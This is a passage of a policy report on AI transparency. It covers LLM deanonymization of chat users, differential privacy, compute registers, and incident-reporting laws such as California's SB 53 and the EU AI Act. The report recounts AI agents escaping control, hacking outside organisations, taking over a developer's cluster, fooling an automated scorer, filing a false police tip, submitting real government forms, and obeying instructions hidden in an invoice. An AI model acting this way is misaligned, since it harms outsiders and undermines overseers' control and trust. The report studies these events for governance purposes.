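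Reporters had to spend time identifying Thelma Arnold, but language models can now do such work with little human effort. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) took text from 338 Hacker News users whose real identities they could verify, removed the direct identifiers, and gave the rest to an AI agent with internet access. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and about 90% of the names it gave were right.

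The researchers also matched accounts across two sets of pseudonymous text. A language model extracted clues such as jobs, places and interests from each account. A search program then found the accounts with the most similar clues, and a language model compared the most likely candidates and rejected weak matches. When the researchers tuned the system so that 90% of its matches were correct, the best version found 68% of the true pairs. The best method without a language model found almost none.

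The Hacker News users had linked their pseudonymous accounts to their real names, so they may be less guarded than most people. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested data closer to the ChatGPT sample, using single conversations from which the owner had already removed identifying details. The conversations came from 1,250 interviews, published by Anthropic, that an AI system conducted with professionals about their work. Li tried 24 interviews with scientists and, using an ordinary language model with web search, linked six to particular scientific works, and so to their authors. Most ChatGPT users would be harder to identify, because scientists publish detailed accounts of their work.

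These results weaken the second of Stein's three safeguards, so users' privacy depends more on the protective order. The order deters lawyers, who would risk their careers by using the logs to identify a stranger, but it would not deter someone who stole a copy. Heavier redaction probably would not solve the problem, because the publishers could not use the logs after OpenAI made 19 billion redactions.

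### Publishing only counts

Another approach, suggested by OpenAI's offer of labels instead of text, is to release statistics but no conversations. The simplest safeguard is to report only on groups of a minimum size. OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) reported on users' occupations only in groups of at least 100 people. It also used automatic labels so that researchers did not read the messages.

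Planted reports can defeat a minimum group size of five, as in the earlier example of rival companies, but an attacker may only need to subtract one published count from another. Suppose a company publishes that 140 employees of a hospital asked ChatGPT about bankruptcy, and that 139 employees other than the director did. Both groups meet a minimum of 100, but the difference between the counts reveals that the director asked.

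Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to each published figure. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006) set out the idea in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A publishing method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

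Adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε (the Greek letter epsilon) means more privacy.

Suppose 12 users received a copied article from a small newspaper. One person can change that count by at most one, so whoever publishes the count can add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. The distribution is symmetric and peaks at zero, and the chance that the noise changes the count by more than t, up or down, is e^(−εt).

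| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the noise | 1 | 10 |
| Half of published results fall between | 11.3 and 12.7 | 5.1 and 18.9 |
| 95% of published results fall between | 9 and 15 | −18 and 42 |
| Chance of a result below zero | About 3 in a million | 15% |
| A reader who was 50% sure that a given person was in the count can become at most | 73% sure | 52.5% sure |

The last row holds even for a reader who already knows the other 11 people. Setting ε = 0.1 keeps the secret very safe but makes the figure nearly useless for a count this small. The same noise would barely affect a count of 12,000, so the method is much better for measuring broad trends than rare harms.

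The guarantee also weakens with each release. If a company publishes the same count 100 times with fresh noise at ε = 0.1, a reader can average the results and get within about three of the truth 95% of the time. The total ε is then 10, so a company has to limit the total across all its releases. If one person can add up to ten conversations to a count, the noise has to be ten times larger to protect that person.

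### What an auditor loses

An auditor who receives only the figure 12 can't tell whether the classifier missed lightly reworded copies, whether ChatGPT reproduced one sentence or a whole article, or what the users asked for. The users' requests matter in this lawsuit because OpenAI accuses the Times of manipulating prompts to force ChatGPT to copy, and only the text of a conversation can show whether ordinary users get copied articles without trying. The auditor also can't tell from a count whether a company deleted or replaced some of the logs before counting.

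Noise also makes false figures harder to catch. If a company published 12 when the true count was 30, it could blame the noise, which at ε = 0.1 would produce a figure of 12 or lower about 8% of the time. Totals for different months or regions no longer have to add up, so an inconsistency is not evidence of a mistake.

The auditor could recover some of this by working from the logs themselves on the company's premises. The auditor could draw a random sample, check the labels against the text and recompute the exact count before the company adds noise to it for publication. A few people would still have to read private conversations, though far fewer conversations than the 20 million in the lawsuit sample.

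## Records of computing power used to train AI models

A record of the computing power used to train a model lists the chips, the hours they ran, the total number of operations, the data centre and the customer who paid. Unlike the chat logs in the New York Times lawsuit, it contains no sensitive messages from users. It fits on one page, but a competent rival could learn a good deal from it.

The earlier formula for total operations applies to larger runs too. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and utilisation, the share of that peak achieved, is 40%:

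20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

### What a rival could work out

This run takes 43.2 million chip-hours. If chips rent for $2 an hour, a rival who saw the record would estimate the cost at about $86 million. The rival could also work out from a start date of 1 March that training should end around 30 May, which leaves time to bring forward a competing launch.

Efficiency is probably the most valuable thing a rival can learn. It can calculate utilisation from the number of chips, the dates and the total number of operations. If the result is 40% and its own engineers manage only 30%, the rival learns that matching that figure would give it a third more training from the same chips. If its own model needed twice as many operations to perform as well, it also learns that somebody has found a better training method.

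Reporting a band hides most of this. Suppose the record gives only a total between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations and a duration of one to three months. At the same price and utilisation, the training could have cost between $14 million and $139 million and used between about 3,200 and 96,000 chips. The rival can no longer calculate utilisation. The record would still reveal a large increase in computing power if the developer's next model moved up a band.

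### Whom the American and European rules chose as readers

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Owners of very large computing clusters, initially those that could reach a peak of 10²⁰ operations a second, also had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

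The 20,000-chip run would have fallen below both thresholds. Its total is about three-fifths of the first threshold, and its peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second is one-fifth of the second threshold. The order created no public register, so outsiders would have learned nothing directly from the reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is ten times lower, and the run passes it on the fifteenth day. Under Recital 112 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a developer should notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the requirements or learning that a model will meet them. A developer that has booked 20,000 chips for 90 days knows before training starts that its model will meet them, so the AI Office could hear about the model while it is still in training, months before the public does.

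The Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list naming the general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Even a complete list would be a poor guide to compute, because the Commission can add models for reasons other than compute. The Commission notes that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive for the models that typically underlie AI agents.

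The AI Office, which also receives reports of serious incidents, gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can demand documents, access models to evaluate them, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

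### The form, field by field

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to fill in the Model Documentation Form and keep it for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Companies that build products on a model should receive their part of the form without asking, whereas the authorities have to ask.

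The table shows the form filled in for the 20,000-chip run, assuming a model with 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 5.2 × 10¹³ tokens of training data, and chips that draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.0 × 10¹¹ | 100–500 billion | 100–500 billion |
| Training data | 5.2 × 10¹³ tokens | 5 × 10¹³ tokens | Nothing |
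| Training time | 90 days; 2 × 10⁶ chip-days | 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Training compute | 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ operations | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | 6.0 × 10⁴ megawatt-hours | 6.0 × 10⁴ megawatt-hours | Nothing |
| Reasons for the main design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

Who sees which figures mostly depends on what each reader has to do. A company adding the model to its payroll software needs to know which hardware will run it, but not what the training cost. The AI Office gets the most detailed figures because it has to decide whether a model is over the threshold. Even these figures are rounded, which protects the developer. The run took 1.8 million chip-days, but the form allows only one significant figure, so the developer reports 2 million. From that and the total, an official could conclude only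 that utilisation was between about 29% and 48%.

National authorities see compute only as a band, but they receive energy use to two significant figures, which lets them estimate compute more precisely. An official who guesses the chip's power draw can divide 60 million kilowatt-hours by 1.4 kilowatts and get 43 million chip-hours. If utilisation is between 30% and 50%, the total must be between 4.6 × 10²⁵ and 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations, a far narrower range than the band in the compute field. These officials have a duty of confidentiality, but they far outnumber the staff of one central office. Giving them energy use as a range too would prevent this.

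Another weakness is that the form has no rule for rounding the compute band. One developer could report 6.2 × 10²⁵ as 10²⁵ by dropping the 6.2, while another could report it as 10²⁶ by rounding to the nearest power of ten. Developers also describe their own measurement methods until the Commission adopts a common one, so two companies could report different totals for identical runs.

*Model Documentation Form* has no field for the location of the training chips or the company that owned them. An official who wanted to check the reported computing total against a cloud provider's bill would first have to identify the provider.

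### What developers publish

The provider's name is the only fact about compute that most developers make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness, nine of them about compute. Nine of the 13 companies named their compute provider. Only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, published the amount of compute used in the final training run.

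| Company | Share of the nine compute indicators met |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 44% |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 22% |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 11% |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0% |

The average was 26%. Developers disclosed the least about the models that outsiders estimated had used the most compute. A voluntary public register would therefore have the least information about the models regulators most want to examine.

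Some companies have also stopped publishing what they used to. AI21 Labs disclosed 6 × 10²³ operations for its model in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 to 41, though part of that drop comes from stricter marking and a different set of companies. The fall in cooperation is easier to interpret. In 2024, 74% of the companies the index's researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025.

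Wan and colleagues suggest that companies hide compute because they see it as a competitive advantage. That can't be the whole explanation, since IBM met every indicator and is still in business. IBM may have had less to lose, however. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, a fraction of what the 20,000-chip run would cost.

### How outsiders overestimated Anthropic

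Without records, outsiders have to guess each term in the formula, and the errors multiply. Suppose an analyst learns from construction permits that a data centre holds 50,000 chips, and assumes that all of them trained one model for 120 days. At 40% utilisation, that comes to 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer used only 20,000 of the chips for 90 days, the estimate is more than three times too high and wrongly puts the training run above 10²⁶ operations.

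Anthropic said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders had been overestimating its training compute, and that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the company as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less", and notes that the figure includes the training that follows pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people outside the company generally overestimate its compute, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

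Analysts who believed that training Claude took several times more operations than it did would have attributed gains from better algorithms to the chips. They would also have expected a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to cover models that it misses. McCandlish said that relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the large-developer threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He conceded that publishing the figures hurts Anthropic competitively, but said the issue had become too important to keep them secret.

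Anthropic's published statement still allows a very wide range of totals. It covers only "most" models, and a reply to the forum post by Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest ones could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The AI Office could ask for each model's total to two significant figures, but everyone else has learned only that the popular estimates were too high, not by how much.

### Whether compute is still worth registering

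The case for a register has always rested on compute being a rough guide to capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls it a useful proxy. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) proposes using compute as a first filter to identify models that developers should report and regulators should examine, then basing decisions about safeguards on tests of the models themselves. Compute works as a first filter because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, when there is no model to test.

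Better algorithms make the compute filter less effective. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match the model trained with 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations using 2.1 × 10²⁵ after one year and 6.9 × 10²⁴ after two. The last figure is below even the EU threshold, although the model would be no less capable.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, adds to the problem. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index of capabilities to April 2024, roughly when developers began to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) warns that pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, does not capture what happens during this later stage. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal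 from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies set common limits based partly on loss.

凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports scores from Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored 127 and 142.5, despite having almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149, although GPT-4.5 had the lower, and so better, loss. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3. These results show that a compute record which stops at the end of pretraining would be badly misleading. They do not show the same problem with total compute, which can include reinforcement learning.

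Compute is harder to fake than loss. Kaplan argues that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. A developer that understated its compute could be caught if someone compared the figure with the cloud provider's bill. Confidential proofs about training runs might eventually allow that comparison without revealing the bill.

A register can also miss most of the work behind a model. Of IBM's $10 million, only $2 million went on the final pretraining run. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the emphasis is on the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. The argument uses a simple model from Ryan Greenblatt:

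software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

Under this model, doubling research compute with the same staff would raise progress by about 37%. This could happen without any single training run getting bigger, in which case a register of runs would show no change.

Companies guard this kind of information closely. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic publishes some figures on how it divides its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to let outside evaluators verify them. A confidential report to a regulator could cover the rest, and would be a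 useful addition to the totals for individual models.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU compute threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI observes that regulators must either deal with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would reduce their work but miss efficient models like Claude, which a compute filter already handles worst.

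A low threshold with a short form seems the better choice. Three hundred one-page notifications a year would not overwhelm an agency if it examined in detail only the models that did well on dangerous tasks. The register could not support the more ambitious plans for international agreements. Those plans, as backslashN points out, assume that governments can monitor every cluster large enough to matter. At 40% utilisation, performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips. If 10²⁵ is enough, it takes about 3,200, and a cluster that size is much easier to hide.

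## Incident reports that AI developers send to governments

A compute record can alert a regulator to a powerful model, but it doesn't show what the model does afterwards. Several governments now also require developers to report incidents. The first such law in the United States, California's SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers send their reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes.

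### California's four kinds of incident

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines as any of these:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
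3. A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A risk counts as "catastrophic" here only if it meets two conditions. First, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. Second, the foreseeable result must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

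OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face and escaped OpenAI's control, so their conduct was on the list. But they injured nobody, and nothing in the published accounts suggests damage close to $1 billion. State officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The deception category was the most likely to apply because it requires no injury or damage. The outside investigators had found that most of the attacking agents were trying to fool OpenAI's automated scorer. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because ExploitGym tested whether models could hack, not whether they would deceive their developer. OpenAI could still have argued that a test scorer is neither a control nor a monitor, or that the episode did not show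 a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer decides whether an incident qualifies before the state has seen any of the facts.

SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer. The law would not require it to report even a fatal incident involving one of those models, though it encourages developers to do so.

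Legislators narrowed the definition of a reportable incident as the bill moved forward. A September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly lists an amendment limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The law's whistleblower section still has a wider definition, under which property damage alone is enough for stolen model weights to count. This wider definition affects which employees the law protects, but not what their employer has to report.

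### Deadlines, readers and redactions

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The form is far shorter than the OECD's and has no place for logs. A developer that learns more can file an amended report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they face no fine under the law if they don't.

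Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal that the public can also use, so Hugging Face could have filed its own report on the attack. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

The Office of Emergency Services and the state's Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or a rival company can't request them. CalMatters (2025) pointed out before the law took effect that even legislators may receive versions without the material that companies call trade secrets.

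Large developers also send the office a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Only staff with a specific need may read these summaries.

The office must also produce an annual report of anonymised totals, with the first due on 1 January 2027. The only recipients SB 53 requires are the Legislature and the Governor, but the public will probably be able to read the report too, because the official listing, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has spaces for each report's title and web address.

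There may be little to read. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the definition. If developers filed only what the law requires, the first report could show no incidents for a year in which agents from several companies hacked outsiders. If the office did count the Hugging Face attack, anonymity would be hard to maintain, because anyone who follows the news would recognise a loss of control during a cybersecurity test.

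The law treats published safety documents differently from incident reports. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

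These descriptions should help readers as METR's list of the material removed from its GPT-5 evaluation does. But METR was an outsider that had read the full text, whereas under SB 53 the company describes its own cuts. The law does not specify who may read the originals or under what conditions. An investigator with a subpoena could presumably demand them, and they should still exist because of the five-year rule.

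### New York, Illinois and the European Union

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, says the law inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Both states give developers less time to report an incident than SB 53 does but, according to Fischer and Presta, define an incident in essentially the same way.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event gave clear evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. It might well have covered the Hugging Face attack. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a text closer to California's.

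The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose job applicants or decide who gets credit.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | From the beginning of 2027 |
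| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Now; the AI Office can enforce it |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, when the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

The EU sets a lower bar than the American states. A "serious incident" under the AI Act is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

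- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Serious harm to one person's health is therefore enough to count as an incident. Under SB 53, however, an injury counts only if it results from stolen model weights, a loss of control or a catastrophic risk.

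Reports under Article 55 go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Reports under Article 73 go to the authority that supervises the market in the country where the incident happened. Article 78 requires these bodies to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests, and to ask only for data they strictly need. None of the three articles provides for an annual public summary like California's.

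### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU does plan to let the public look up the high-risk systems themselves. Developers must register them in an EU database, and so must public authorities that use them. A public entry lists the developer, the system's purpose, the data it uses, roughly how it works and whether it is still on the market.

Entries for systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. These entries omit the description of the system's data and logic. An official who looked up a police force's face-recognition system would find its maker and purpose, but would have to look elsewhere to learn how it worked. Since the public can't read this section anyway, the omission mainly makes the official's job harder, though it also limits the damage if someone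 steals the database.

The database will not contain incident reports, so a reader might see that a developer had recalled a system but not find out whom the system had harmed.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those dates, there will be little to register and few incidents that Article 73 requires anyone to report.

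### How the laws handled the breakouts of 2026

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, although lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta doubt that it met the definition of a serious incident, since it caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

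The Act also exempts research, and OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. The exemption seems to apply most clearly to the unreleased model that ran most of the attacking agents. It is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

The notification prompted further questions. The AI Office considered the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and asked for more, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic received a request because one of its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the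 companies monitor the use of their models.

Several accounts, including Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), call this an investigation. But a Commission spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027 and could end in a fine.

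The European Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report with the EU on another incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office already knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv's headline presents the report as compulsory, but the article says the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it.

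In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta instead opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI for details about its models' security and risks, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued, arguing that OpenAI's lack of safeguards had led to the attack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A subpoena lets the state compel disclosure, which METR's investigators could not do. But Bonta had to know about the attack to investigate it, and he knew because Hugging Face and OpenAI had announced it.

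*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI itself had asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September, according to Pho, he was saying that Governor Gavin Newsom had been wrong to veto his earlier, broader bill.

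### How long companies waited

After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it took a month to tell the Australian government, which it did by e-mailing an inbox for general enquiries. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. If the 15-day and 72-hour rules had covered the breach, OpenAI would have missed both deadlines.

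Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Anthropic's delay in reporting a false tip to the Philadelphia police had a different cause, which was slow detection. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a model submitted the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard from Anthropic in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Anthropic could still have met California's 15-day deadline, which starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company that watches its agents less closely therefore gets more time before it has to report.

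Hoefer also describes a test in which Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

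The applications did little harm, so they were similar to a near miss, and SB 53 would not have required a report. They were still worth reporting because the model repeated the mistake. If someone had noticed and corrected it in May, the August applications might not have happened.

Anthropic's disclosures suggest that the publicity around Hugging Face made at least some companies more forthcoming, but Google's silence makes it hard to say the same of the whole industry.

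### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the White House's AI task force said that developers must report such incidents immediately and promptly fix any damage, according to Hoefer. The task force is officially called the Super Intelligence Force because the administration refers to AI as "super intelligence".

In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no general US federal duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm. Listed companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide it matters to investors. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, so this rule may soon apply to it. Every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. An agent that escapes from a test may trigger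 neither rule if the escape exposes no such data and the company decides it doesn't matter to investors.

At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design a federal reporting process. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

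The guidance covers much more than SB 53. A "control incident", in its terms, happens when an agent does something serious that nobody told it to do and so weakens its operator's controls, even if this affects nobody outside the company. The takeover of OpenAI's own computing cluster in July, which METR's investigators could not examine, would probably qualify. A near miss is an event that stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

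The guidance puts attacks by outsiders in a different category from control incidents. In the invented Halden Freight case, an agent obeyed instructions that someone had hidden in an invoice. That would not be a control incident, because the attacker directed the agent's actions. Michael's process may still cover such cases, since the task force is also interested in hacks and in users who trick models into breaking their rules.

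The three agencies will receive reports through channels that the guidance sets up. Beyond that, the administration has not made clear who will read them, or whether Congress, the states or other developers will see even a summary. The National Security Agency might have its own reasons to keep a reported weakness quiet, because it breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones.

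The federal process could also reduce the information California receives. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the bill's. A developer could then comply by following the federal standard, even if it didn't require reports to California. The state should insist on receiving copies of the federal reports before it designates a standard.

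### Whether to keep the reports confidential

California's Legislature justified keeping incident reports secret by finding that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of a flaw that other attackers could still use. The reason is weaker once the developer has fixed the flaw, but SB 53's exemption has no end date.

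Confidentiality also lets companies report sooner. A developer can send a regulator a rough account within 72 hours and correct it later. A public statement made that early might be wrong, or might have to leave out too much to be useful. If OpenAI had sent Australia a confidential preliminary report, the government could have checked its own systems a month earlier.

The most common reason given for keeping incident reports secret is to encourage candour, which is also the aim that SB 53 serves least well. As Hoefer notes, a candid report can become evidence against the company that wrote it, and the state can still read a report that is kept from the public. California's Attorney General, the only official who can seek fines under SB 53, may also handle the reports. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to write as little as the form allows. Aviation's reporting systems address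 this problem with a safe harbour, which SB 53 does not offer companies.

Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether the government is doing its job. On 1 August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before their release, but did not publish it. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the process remained confidential. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release. The White House had shown it to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

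The arguments for keeping incident reports secret do not apply well to this framework. It is a set of rules for companies, so it should contain no customer data and need not contain company secrets. If some tests would lose their value once developers knew them, the White House could withhold those and publish the rest. Large companies can currently prepare for a review that their smaller competitors have seen no description of.

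The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the part of the Commerce Department that assesses the safety of new AI models, has also become more secretive. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, found that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August.

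Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the President could bring it more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The reporting does not show that anyone has changed a finding, but now that the centre has stopped publishing its work, outside researchers can no longer look for signs of such changes. A state that passed its incident reports to the federal government would have no easy way to find out what happened to them.

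### GovAI's proposals

In September 2026 Zaheed Kara of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, proposed changes to the American state laws and the EU's rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public had learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and their victims. The compulsory reporting systems had not brought them to light. Kara recommends that governments:

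1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by testing safe harbours.
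7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure the whole industry learns the lessons.

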